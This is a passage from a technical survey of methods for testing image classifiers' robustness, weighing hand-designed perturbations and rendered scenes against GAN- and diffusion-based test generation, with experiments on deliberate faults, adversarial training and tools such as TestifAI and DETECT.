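Renderers weaken the claim that hand-designed tests add no errors of their own. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, the ResNet-18 recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84%. The 3D models evidently differed from the real objects in some way, so the coffee result rests on a mug that the classifier rarely recognised even under easy conditions. To check whether renderings predict results on real objects, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. The photographs gave the same outcome as the renderings 85% of the time,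 which is good evidence for the method, though it comes from one room.

### Combining transformations

Several things usually vary at once in real images, and testing them together exposes more failures. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy was 60% against the worst shift, 45% against the worst rotation and 31% against the worst combination. Leclerc and colleagues found that their classifier generally recognised an orange at double zoom but failed in one sunny mountain scene, a failure that separate tests of zoom and background would have missed.

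Combinations of changes are hard to test because there are so many. With five severities and the option of leaving a change out, three changes give 6³ = 216 combinations, four give 1,296, and ten give about 60 million. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) runs only the combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results of the rest. For three changes, it runs the unaltered images, 15 single changes and 75 pairs, and predicts the results of the 125 triples.

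TestifAI trains a random forest of 100 decision trees to predict a classifier's accuracy under combined changes. Each training example consists of the severity settings and whether the classifier got one altered input right. Given new settings, the forest estimates the classifier's accuracy. Multiplying the accuracies under each change would be enough if the changes acted independently, but they often interact. For example, a classifier that gets 90% of images right under blur, 80% under a change of scale and 70% under a change of contrast would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three if the changes were independent. TestifAI also saves time by feeding in images in batches of 100 and stopping once the measured accuracy has settled.

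Arif and colleagues tried this on digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They also ran every combination to get the true figures. More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the truth, but this includes the combinations on which the forest was trained. TestifAI had run none of the 27 combinations in which all three changes have a severity of at least 3, so these are a harder test. The estimated average for this group was off by at most 10.9 points. Skipping the triples saved 58% of the classifier runs, and early stopping raised this to 62–83% on the image tasks. With four changes, TestifAI needs to run only 171 of the 1,296 combinations, and its average error was similar.

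An estimate that is off by ten points is too inaccurate to check a requirement like those of Hu and colleagues, which classifiers often missed by less than one point. The estimates are more useful for choosing which combinations to run in full. Testers have no failing images to inspect until they run those combinations.

Combining changes also makes the label less certain. Arif and colleagues show two pictures with the same total severity, one with four changes that is still plausible and one with three that probably isn't. They suggest filtering out bad images with a realism score, Kernel Inception Distance, but pictures with equal scores could be recognisable or unrecognisable. The score also relies on a second neural network, which hand-designed tests were meant to avoid.

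### What hand-designed changes cannot reach

Dunn and colleagues rightly object that no blur or rotation can replace the snow behind a dog with grass, or make the dog put out its tongue. Combining rotations, blurs and contrast changes doesn't help, because the dog is still in the snow. Arif and colleagues accept a similar limit, recommending TestifAI for exploring a given family of changes but not for discovering new ones.

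A renderer can overcome part of the objection. It can place the same dog on snow and then on grass, and move its tongue if someone has built a 3D model with a movable one. But this takes much more work than programming a blur. Leclerc and colleagues collected 3D models for 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a search using those models doesn't test the other 984.

Defenders of hand-designed perturbations argue that a narrow test with a certain label can be more useful than a broad test with a doubtful one. When Dunn and colleagues asked people to check their generated tests, about 80% of the tests had kept their original label. At that rate, around 40 of 200 reported failures would be false alarms, and the developer would have to look through all 200 to find them. Mild rotation keeps the label, so a program can count the failures without human review. It can also run the same test after each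 retraining and compare the results directly, whereas a search guided by the classifier produces different images for each new version.

This is a convincing answer for a developer checking a requirement, especially if the test result determines whether a new version goes into use. It is weaker for a developer looking for an unknown fault, who can look at 50 pairs of generated images, discard 10 bad ones and still notice that the sky keeps changing in the other 40.

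## The case that a generator inherits the gaps in its data

The set of all images that a generator can make from latent vectors is its range. A search over latent vectors covers only this range, so it can find an unknown classifier fault only if at least one image in the range exposes it. Hand-written tests have gaps too, but anyone can read through the tests and see what is missing, whereas nobody has a list of what a generator leaves out.

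Sceptics expect the worst gaps to involve unlikely pairings of object and surroundings. A pairing can be hard to reach in four ways:

- No training image shows it, so the generator had no example to learn from.
- Some training images show it, but the generator dropped it.
- The generator produces it, but very rarely.
- No latent vector produces it, and the search gets there only by pushing the generator's activations outside their normal range. The output then no longer follows the learned distribution.

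More varied training data would help if a pairing is missing from the data, a better generator would help if the generator dropped the pairing, and more computing time would help if the pairing is rare.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Generators can produce combinations of features that are missing from their training data. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and VAEs on artificial images whose features they controlled. One set of images showed a coloured disc that varied in size, horizontal position, vertical position and proportion of red, which gave about 2,000 possible combinations. They trained on between 10 and 400 of these combinations and checked which ones the generator produced. They counted a combination as present if its share of the generated images was at least a tenth of each training combination's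 share of the training images.

With only 10 or 20 combinations in the training data, the generators reproduced those almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, they produced many new ones. Images of three handwritten digits gave a similar result. The outcome depended on the variety of combinations. Changing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of images.

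Another experiment trained a generator on pictures of two solid objects. In the smaller version, with four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours, the training pictures always showed a torus and a cone in blue and red, and the generator only occasionally drew them in other colours. In the larger version, with nine pairs of each, the training pictures showed a cone and a cylinder in only two of the nine colour pairs, but the generator drew them in all nine about equally often.

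These results count against the simplest form of the sceptic's case. A generator trained on many kinds of fruit, with and without leaves, might draw a lemon among leaves without ever having seen one. But the artificial images had only a few features, which mostly varied independently, while in photographs thousands of features vary together. *Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction* (2021) ran a similar test on photographs of celebrities. It used an energy-based model, a generator that scores how plausible an image is and makes new images by adjusting noise to improve the score. The training data left out 11 pairs of attributes, such as men with a fringe. The model produced the missing pairs, but each appeared in less than 1% of samples.

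### Objects that GANs leave out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects that appear in a GAN's training photographs but not in its output. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. They then compared how much area each kind of object covered, and summed up the differences in a single number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

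FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each kind of object in the generated and training images. The covariance matrices Σ_g and Σ_t measure how much the counts vary and which ones rise and fall together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 if all these statistics match.

For GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN was much closer to the data than the older models but still differed from it by more than chance would explain. Its images had too few doors, wardrobes and people. Images from a Progressive GAN trained on churches had too few people, cars and fences.

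A low count might only mean that the GAN draws people so badly that the segmentation network misses them. To check, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and looked for the closest image that the generator's later layers could make. Given the right input, the later layers can make any image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce a photograph, neither can the whole generator. The method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so a poor reconstruction of a photograph probably reflects a limit of the generator.

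Large human figures were absent from the reconstructions, rather than blurred or distorted. The GAN didn't always leave out the rarest objects. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet it left out people. Bau and colleagues suggest that GANs skip what is hard to draw. A tester therefore can't predict the gaps just by counting objects in the training data.

A generator can produce good-looking images and still have gaps. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier only on images from BigGAN-deep, a variant of the generator that Dunn's group used. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 27.9% lower than that of one trained on real images. Its errors also revealed particular classes that the generator had failed to capture. The two most common scores for GAN images did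 not predict these results.

### The arithmetic of rare images

A generator may be able to produce a pairing that a tester never sees. If a fraction p of its images show the pairing, the chance that n random images include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a pairing that appears in one image in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 gives

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The tester needs about 300,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Generating that many takes under two hours with a GAN and about a week with a diffusion model, at the speeds Maryam and colleagues measured.

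A class-conditional generator considerably improves the odds of finding a rare pairing of object and background. Suppose one in 100,000 images shows a lemon among leaves, and "lemon" is one of 1,000 equally common classes. All the images with this pairing are in the lemon class, so they make up one in 100 of its images. A tester who asks for 100 lemons then has a 63% chance of seeing at least one among leaves.

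That calculation assumes the generator makes the pairing as often as it appears in the training data. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared how often attributes appeared in training images of faces and clothes and in the output of generators trained on them. The frequencies shifted more for BigGAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models with similar image-quality scores. The shifts were generally small, but a rare pairing could lose most of its share with little effect on the overall statistics. If the generator drew leafy lemons a tenth as often as they appear in the data, the chance of seeing at least one among 100 lemons would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

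A guided search can find lemons with leaves more often than random sampling because it starts from an ordinary lemon and changes the image to lower the classifier's confidence in "lemon". The latent vectors that produce leaves may be a tiny fraction of the whole, but the search can still reach them if confidence keeps falling along the way. For that to happen, even the first traces of green must affect the classifier. The search also stops at the first failure, so it won't reach the leaves if a slightly warmer yellow fools the classifier sooner.

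Guidance doesn't help with a pairing that lies outside the range, as long as the search changes only the latent vector.

### Pushing activations outside their normal range

The search by Dunn and colleagues also changes activations inside the generator, so it can leave the range. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, and possibly others, so changing their inputs may produce images that no latent vector does.

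Whether it does so depends on how far it moves individual neurons. In their 2020 paper, Dunn and colleagues ran one version of the search that changed only the first six layers of BigGAN. The average change that made ResNet-50 fail had a size of 89, measured in standard deviations of each neuron's activation. A change of that size would move each activation by 0.28 standard deviations if it were spread evenly over 100,000 activations, which is well within the normal range, but by 8.9 if it were concentrated on 100, which is far beyond anything that ordinary latent vectors would cause. A limit on the total size therefore does not keep the activations normal.

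An image made with abnormal activations can still be a useful test if people recognise the object. But the tester can no longer argue that it represents natural variation the generator learned from data, because the generator never made such images during training.

Changing a generator's activations directly may also fail to produce an unusual combination of objects. *GAN Dissection* (2018) identified 20 units that cause doors to appear in a GAN trained on churches, and set them to their average value for doors at chosen places in a scene. This usually added a door on buildings, one whose size, material and style suited the building. It added nothing in the sky or on a tree, because the later layers cancelled the change. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) likewise found it nearly impossible to add a door to trees or sky.

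This is good evidence that a GAN's later layers can suppress unlikely pairings, but it doesn't prove that a search could never produce them. Setting 20 units to a fixed value is a crude change. A gradient search can adjust many neurons at several layers and may find a combination that the later layers don't cancel.

### Lemons among leaves

Dunn and colleagues probably encountered such a gap when they tested their method on classifiers with deliberate faults. One of the eight faults was to classify fruit with leaves as oranges and fruit without leaves as lemons. The researchers created each fault by training a classifier on several hundred hand-picked ImageNet pictures, sometimes with deliberately wrong labels. They then checked each classifier on two small sets of held-out pictures, one with the same bias as the training pictures and one with the opposite bias. A classifier with the intended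 fault should do well on the first set and badly on the second.

They generated 200 tests for each classifier. Half began with an orange that the search had to turn into a "lemon", and half began with a lemon to be turned into an "orange". If the classifier relied on leaves, the oranges should lose leaves and the lemons should gain them. When the researchers compared each pair of images by eye, they found that leaves disappeared in 69% of the tests that began with oranges but appeared in only 11% of those that began with lemons. Someone who looked at ten of the lemon tests would have a 31% chance of seeing no added leaves.

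Dunn and colleagues think the most likely reason is that BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves. The same classifier responded when leaves vanished from the oranges, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, adding leaves may take a larger change than removing them, or the search may have found an easier way to make a lemon look like an orange, such as changing its colour. A tester could check by generating a few thousand lemons without searching and counting those with leaves.

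The pairing was still possible, since 11% is well above zero. The percentages can't establish whether BigGAN generates leafy lemons from a few latent vectors or the changes to its activations produced them.

### Why the generator and the classifier can share a gap

BigGAN and the classifiers that Dunn and colleagues tested all learned from ImageNet. Suppose such a dataset contains 1,000 lemons, none with leaves, and many oranges with leaves. A classifier can then learn that a fruit with leaves is never a lemon, and no training image contradicts this rule. Because the GAN learns from the same images, its discriminator can learn that a lemon among leaves is never a real photograph. Training then discourages the generator from producing such images, which makes the classifier's fault hard to find by searching the generator.

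Perfect training would not solve the problem. An ideal GAN would omit nothing that is in the data, but it would generate leafy lemons exactly as often as they appear there, which in this example is never. The new combinations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues observed were departures from this ideal. A tester who needs missing pairings therefore depends on the generator's errors to produce them.

If 100 of the 1,000 lemons had leaves, the generator and the classifier would both have examples to learn from, and the classifier would make fewer training errors by ignoring the leaves. A classifier is therefore likely to rely most on features that hardly vary within a class, and the generator has the fewest examples of variation in those same features. Dunn and colleagues say they aim to test changes to features that vary in the training data, which would hardly include leaves on lemons.

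A tester can reduce the overlap by using a generator trained on other data. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, which may include combinations that ImageNet lacks. But web photos of polar bears usually show them on snow too, so a larger collection can have the same gaps.

### Diffusion models and unusual combinations

A tester can ask a text-to-image diffusion model for an unlikely pairing directly, but the model may not draw it. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked for a butterfly in a beehive often drew a butterfly on a flower. Requests for a duck almost always produced images with water, and requests for a polar bear produced images with snow. The paper defines one concept as contextually contradicting another if the model associates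 the first with something that conflicts with the second. Butterflies and beehives are compatible in themselves, but the model associates butterflies with flowers.

Diffusion models make this worse because their early steps fix the layout and large areas of colour, while later steps add detail but cannot undo the layout. Given a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the model had already laid out a night scene with a moon after the first few steps.

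Huberman and colleagues therefore changed the prompt partway through. For a camping tent in a bedroom, the first steps used "a pillow fort in a bedroom", and later steps switched to the tent. A language model chose the substitutes and the moment to switch. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that can read images, scored how well each result matched the full prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100. The researchers used two text-to-image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and three sets of prompts:

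| Prompts | FLUX | FLUX, staged prompts | SD3 | SD3, staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! (500 scenes that defy common sense) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard (100 difficult prompts from Whoops!) | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench (40 contradictory prompts) | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

FLUX scored 93.5 on simple, ordinary prompts, so the strange ones caused trouble. The two lower rows overstate how often FLUX has this trouble, because the researchers chose those prompts to be hard. Staging the prompts helped but left a large gap. In a separate comparison, 61 people judged the staged version a better match for the prompt than plain FLUX 81% of the time.

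Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that SD3 succeeds in more than 80% of single-object tasks but often in fewer than half of those with several objects. To find out why, they trained small diffusion models on rendered scenes, such as a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. They left out between 0 and 80 of the 100 colour pairs but kept every colour on both shapes.

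The more pairs the researchers left out of training, the worse the models became at drawing unseen pairs. Larger training sets helped, but the decline remained. Performance fell most on unseen combinations of colour and position. The same decline occurred with ten kinds of everyday object, where the models often drew only one object from an unseen pair. Uneven frequencies mattered much less. In simple two-object scenes, the models learned individual colours and positions with over 90% accuracy even when some were far more common than others. The decline on unseen pairs fits the finding of Zhao, Ren and colleagues that generators must be trained on many combinations before they produce new ones.

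Unusual attributes cause similar failures. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, blame "common knowledge bias", a strong link between an object and its usual attributes. When they asked for a hairy octopus, the model's attention to "hairy" weakened in the middle and late steps. To strengthen the effect of "hairy", they run the model on both "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus" at each step and add a multiple of the difference between the two noise predictions to the usual prediction. Strengthening the attribute too much distorts the octopus, so they use a second technique to preserve its shape.

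On RareBench, a set of prompts for objects with unusual attributes, a language model scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 76.5 out of 100 for unusual actions and 77 for unusual textures. The remedy raised these scores to 91 and 90.5. It helped less with unusual relations between objects, where the score rose only from 74 to 76.5. Sceptics worry about how a generator pairs objects with surroundings, which is closer to relations than to actions or textures, so the larger gains are less relevant here.

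Newer models do better even without such remedies. *DOS* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for pairs of objects that usually appear against different backgrounds, such as a deer and a sea turtle. SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion, drew both objects properly in 46% of images, and SD3.5 did so in 78%. Changing how the model represents the prompt raised these rates to 68.5% and 85.5%. SD3.5 and FLUX both date from 2024, and models released since then may well do better still. These results suggest that the gaps in generators are shrinking, though a prompt helps only with a pairing that someone has thought of.

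### What a partial generator can still find

The lemon result supports Dunn and colleagues' reply that a partial generator can still reveal some faults. BigGAN seems to have drawn leafy lemons poorly, but it could draw oranges with and without leaves, and the oranges exposed the fault in 69% of tests. Images of either class can reveal a fault that confuses the two, so the generator needs to draw the relevant feature well in only one of them.

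Replacing the GAN with a generator that does not drop modes, as they suggest, would help with pairings the GAN drops but not with pairings missing from the training data, and rare pairings would stay rare.

Even according to the reply, the faults a search finds are not a representative sample. If a generator missed faults at random, a tester could use the number found to estimate how many remained. But the misses probably cluster around unlikely pairings, where classifiers also tend to be weakest, so any such estimate would be too low. Repairing the classifier makes this bias worse, because each round of searching and retraining removes only faults that the generator can reach. Eventually the search may find almost nothing, even though the classifier still fails on every lemon among leaves.

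## Whether the two kinds of test find different faults

Nobody knows all the faults of an ordinary classifier, so a tester who finds one cannot easily show that other tests would have missed it. Dunn and colleagues therefore taught eight classifiers one known fault each and checked whether their search revealed it. They also tested whether training a classifier to resist pixel changes fixes the failures that their search finds in ordinary classifiers.

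### Eight deliberate faults

Each of the eight classifiers had learned to tell two similar classes apart by one irrelevant feature, as with the oranges and lemons. Dunn and colleagues examined 100 tests starting from each class and counted those in which the feature had visibly changed in the direction expected from the fault.

| What the classifier learned | Tests showing the fault, starting from the class named first | Starting from the class named second |
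|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on the right, cup with handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp in strong colours, volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
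| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

The 16 rates average 44%, which is impressive given that the search had no information about the faults. Dunn and colleagues suspect that some rates were low because the generator could not easily make the change, as with the leafy lemons, or because the classifier had learned a slightly different rule from the intended one. For example, a classifier trained on mugs with right-hand handles might respond to any curved edge on the right of the picture.

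Dunn and colleagues accept that their labelling was partly subjective, and they published many of the image pairs so that readers could check it. A more serious problem is that the people who counted knew which feature to look for, while a tester in ordinary use would have to notice the fault among everything else that changes. This would be easy with the alp and the volcano, because the colours shift in about nine tests out of ten. But the mug's handle would switch sides in about three of 20 pairs, and a tester could easily put that down to chance.

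The experiment also had no control. A search that turns a "palace" into a "castle" might add clouds even if the classifier ignores the sky, for instance if BigGAN tends to generate castles under cloud. A rate is therefore evidence that the search detected the fault only to the extent that it exceeds the rate for a classifier without the fault. Dunn and colleagues ran the same search on EfficientNet-B4 with the same eight pairs of classes, which would have been a suitable control, but they did not report how often the sky clouded over or the leaves disappeared in that run. The missing control probably matters little for a rate of 94% but could matter a lot for a rate of 9%.

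### Which of the eight faults need a generator

Dunn and colleagues give the detection rate of existing methods as 0%, a figure they argued for but did not measure. Their argument is sound for pixel perturbations. A pixel search would very likely make all eight classifiers fail, but each final image would look the same as its seed, so nobody could tell by comparing the two that the classifier relied on the sky or the handle.

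The 0% figure for hand-designed transformations is probably wrong for three of the eight faults. A mirror image moves the handle of a mug from right to left and turns a downward slope into an upward one. If a classifier relies on either feature, its answer should change on many mirrored photographs, and the tester would know why. Reducing a picture's colour saturation would expose the alp and volcano fault in the same way. These changes are standard, and each needs only one run of the classifier per photograph, compared with 0.8 minutes for a generated test. The generator search did worst on the mug and the screwdriver, the two faults a mirror image would expose most directly.

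That leaves five faults beyond the standard transformations: snow behind a wolf, cloud above a palace, a lit screen, a dog's tongue and leaves around fruit. The search revealed these in 46% of tests on average. The screen is a borderline case, because DeepXplore can add black squares, and a square that happened to cover a lit screen would look much like a screen that is off.

A more elaborate hand-designed test could find some of the five faults. ImageNet-9, a test collection with nine broad classes, contains images of objects cut out along their outlines and pasted onto other backgrounds. A program can choose the new backgrounds at random, so the tester has to think of varying the background but not of snow in particular. This method could expose the wolf fault and perhaps the palace fault. It could also put a lemon among leaves more reliably than BigGAN did, by pasting it onto the background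 from an image of an orange. But it needs an accurate outline of every object, and it can't change the object itself, such as the position of a dog's tongue.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Dunn and colleagues make. Their search can reveal faults that rotation, blur and colour changes would miss, including some that would take a lot of work to reach by hand. But the experiment does not show that the search finds everything the simpler tests would find, and the search looks distinctly worse than those tests would be on the mug and the screwdriver.

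### Whether one fix cures both kinds of failure

The faults in ordinary classifiers are harder to compare, since nobody chose them and many have no name. Dunn and colleagues treated two failures as sharing a fault if the same fix would correct both. Their fix was adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly searches for small pixel changes that cause mistakes, and the classifier learns to give the right answer despite them.

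The experiment used pixel tests and generated tests made for two ordinary classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50. Every test had to fool its classifier by a clear margin. The tests were then run on two hardened versions of ResNet-50. One was trained against changes of limited ℓ2 size and still classified 35% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ2 size of 3. The other was trained against changes of limited ℓ∞ size and classified about 30% correctly under attack at a limit of 4/255. If the generated tests exposed the same faults as the pixel tests, the hardened classifiers should score about the same on both.

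The hardened classifiers scored much lower on the generated tests, and Dunn and colleagues concluded that the faults differ. But only about 80% of generated tests keep their label, and when the label no longer fits, a classifier that correctly recognises the new class is marked wrong. If a hardened classifier scored 56% on pixel tests and did equally well on correctly labelled generated tests, then out of 100 generated tests it would get 56% of the 80 correctly labelled ones right, or about 45, and none of the other 20. The last column of the table gives this expected score for all four comparisons.

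| Tests made for | Hardened ResNet-50 | Score on pixel tests | Score on generated tests | Score expected from label errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ2 | 56% | 27% | 45% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ∞ | 53% | 24% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 36% | 25% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 32% | 22% | 26% |

Label errors explain only part of the difference for the EfficientNet-B4 tests, leaving a gap of about 18 points, but they explain most of it for the ResNet-50 tests, leaving about four points. Dunn and colleagues do not give the number of tests behind these percentages. If there were 200, chance would typically move a score of 25% by three points in either direction, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for different faults is much stronger for EfficientNet-B4 than for ResNet-50.

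The hardened classifiers' ordinary accuracy is 57.9% for the ℓ2 version and 55.5% for the ℓ∞ version, and they lose only about two points on the EfficientNet-B4 pixel tests. Hardening may have fixed the faults, or pixel changes made for EfficientNet-B4 may have little effect on any ResNet-50, hardened or not, because the two networks have different designs. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50 tests fool the hardened classifiers more often because the design is the same. Running the EfficientNet-B4 tests on an ordinary ResNet-50 would have separated the effect of hardening from the effect of design. The ResNet-50 tests avoid this problem, but they are the ones with the small gap.

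### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation assumes that a hardened classifier never gives an image its original label when that label no longer applies. If it sometimes does, the expected scores rise and the gaps widen, which would strengthen Dunn and colleagues' case.

The 80% figure is less certain because it comes from the group's 2020 search. The 2021 search had no explicit limit and had a margin to reach, so it may have pushed more images out of their class. For label errors to explain the whole difference, only about 45–48% of the tests for EfficientNet-B4 and 69% of those for ResNet-50 could have kept their labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran the same search and found that all 20 of its altered ImageNet pizzas still looked like pizzas to people. After it altered images of the digit 5, only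 54% of the handwritten ones and 46% of the house numbers were still a 5. A share as low as 48% is therefore possible for this method, but there is no sign of this in their small ImageNet sample.

The seeds may also have had wrong labels. In the 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues asked people to check unaltered BigGAN images that the classifier had accepted. These reviewers rejected about 53 of every 192 as not showing the intended class. The researchers removed the rejected images in 2020 but do not describe a similar check in 2021. If the same share of the 2021 seeds had wrong labels, only about 58% of the generated tests would have correct labels (0.72 × 0.8). The expected scores for the EfficientNet-B4 tests would then fall to 32% and 31%, still above the observed 27% and 24%. For the ResNet-50 tests, they would fall to 21% and 19%, below the observed scores, so those tests would no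 longer count as evidence.

This second correction is probably too large. An ordinary classifier had accepted the rejected seeds, so a hardened one might accept many of them too. If the pixel tests started from the same generated images, the bad seeds would lower the scores on both kinds of test, and no correction would be needed. Scoring the hardened classifiers on the unaltered seeds would have answered most of these questions with almost no extra work.

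Even a large gap would not show how generated tests compare with hand-designed transformations. Generated changes are far bigger than the pixel changes the classifiers were trained against, and other kinds of large changes might also fool those classifiers. To show that the generator finds new faults, a researcher would have to make a classifier robust to rotation, blur and colour changes, then check whether it still fails the generated tests.

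### Coarse changes, fine changes and the cost of hardening

The group's 2020 paper gives better evidence that generated changes and pixel changes expose different faults, because people checked the labels in its experiments. Dunn and colleagues restricted the search to six of BigGAN's 18 layers at a time and measured how large a change each classifier could take before it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. The table gives the average sizes, in standard deviations of each neuron's activation. Layers have different numbers of neurons, so the sizes are comparable only within a column.

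| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, hardened (ℓ2) | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, hardened (ℓ∞) | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Hardening made ResNet-50 much more robust to fine changes, such as the texture of a brick, but coarse changes about a third as large as before could now fool it. The researchers suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on fine detail. Hardening trains a classifier to ignore this detail, so it relies more on coarse features, some of which are also irrelevant to the label. Since hardening reduced one kind of failure and made the other easier to cause, there is good evidence that the two come from different faults.

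On handwritten digits, hardening made no difference to how well classifiers handled coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues suggest this is because the images are simple and have few coarse features to vary. But Engstrom and colleagues had found that hardening made digit classifiers much worse at recognising rotated and shifted digits, so the result may depend on which coarse change the tester makes.

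The smaller sizes in the column for coarse changes may have other causes. The four classifiers are in the same order there as in ordinary accuracy, and a less accurate classifier may be closer to a mistake on every image. Hardening also tends to make a classifier's gradients match what people see more closely, which could help a gradient search find a coarse change sooner.

The search does not always find the smallest change. A search over all 18 layers can also make any change available in the middle six, so the smallest change over all 18 can never be larger than the smallest in the middle six. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the average change found was about 36 over all layers and about 22 over the middle six. The figures therefore reflect how easily this search succeeds as well as how robust the classifier is. Still, poor accuracy alone cannot explain why the hardened classifiers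 did so much better on fine changes.

### The same result without a generator

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, swapped image backgrounds and found a similar drawback to hardening. They tested 20 hardened networks, half with ℓ2 limits and half with ℓ∞ limits, on two versions of ImageNet-9. One version pastes each object onto a background from another image of the same class, and the other uses a background from any class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a classifier relies on the background.

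Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger drop than an ordinary network. The ResNet-50 with the loosest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of the accuracy it had on the first version, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because the drop is measured relative to each network's own accuracy, the hardened networks' poor overall accuracy is a less likely explanation here than in the layer experiments.

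A small example shows why an ℓ2 limit has this effect. Suppose a classifier computes its score from two features, the shape of the object and the background, which always have the same value in the training data. The classifier gives the same scores on that data whether it uses the shape alone, with weights (1, 0), or both features equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5). An attacker who can change the features by up to ε in ℓ2 norm can shift the score by up to ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. That is ε if the classifier uses the shape alone, but only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε, if it uses both. Training against this attacker therefore favors weights that use the background as well as the shape.

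With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, so the score shifts by ε whichever weights the classifier uses. Using the background then helps only if its values vary more than the shape's, because the classifier can get the same score from it with a smaller weight. Moayeri and colleagues proved the general formula behind this argument for a linear model, and it fits the weaker effect they found in the ℓ∞ networks.

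They also ran the networks on ImageNet-C, the set of graded corruptions. Accuracy on it was roughly the same share of accuracy on uncorrupted images for hardened and ordinary networks, so noise, blur and fog as a group did not reveal the hardened networks' greater reliance on backgrounds. These corruptions leave objects on their usual backgrounds. The result is direct evidence for part of the case for generators, because a standard hand-designed benchmark missed a fault shared by a whole family of classifiers.

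But a different hand-designed test found it. Someone had to think of swapping backgrounds, though by then they were an obvious thing to test. The generator search pointed to coarse features in general, and people still had to work out which ones mattered, while the background test isolated one feature and measured it precisely. A developer could sensibly use the search to get ideas for what to test, then write the precise test by hand.

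### DETECT: changing one feature at a time

A tool from January 2026 makes this easier. Chen and colleagues built DETECT, which changes a single number inside StyleGAN and checks what happened to the picture. Their StyleGAN has 9,088 such numbers, called channels, and many of them control one recognisable feature, such as eyebrows or lighting. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, DETECT works as follows:

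1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score for glasses.
2. Use gradients, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies, to estimate how strongly each channel affects the score. Keep the 15 strongest channels in each coarse or middle layer and the five strongest in each fine layer.
3. Change each of these channels on its own, by a fixed step large enough to be visible, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. Keep the channels that cut the score by more than 40%.
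4. Show a vision-language model (a language model that can read images) the original face, the altered face and a map of the differences. Ask only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.
5. Repeat the question for several faces and take a majority vote. If the glasses stayed the same, the channel controls a spurious feature.

For channels that do add or remove glasses, DETECT adjusts the size of the change until the classifier's answer is about to switch. The vision-language model then labels the new image, because the original label may no longer apply. Changing one channel at a time avoids most of the guesswork in Dunn's search, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two features change together.

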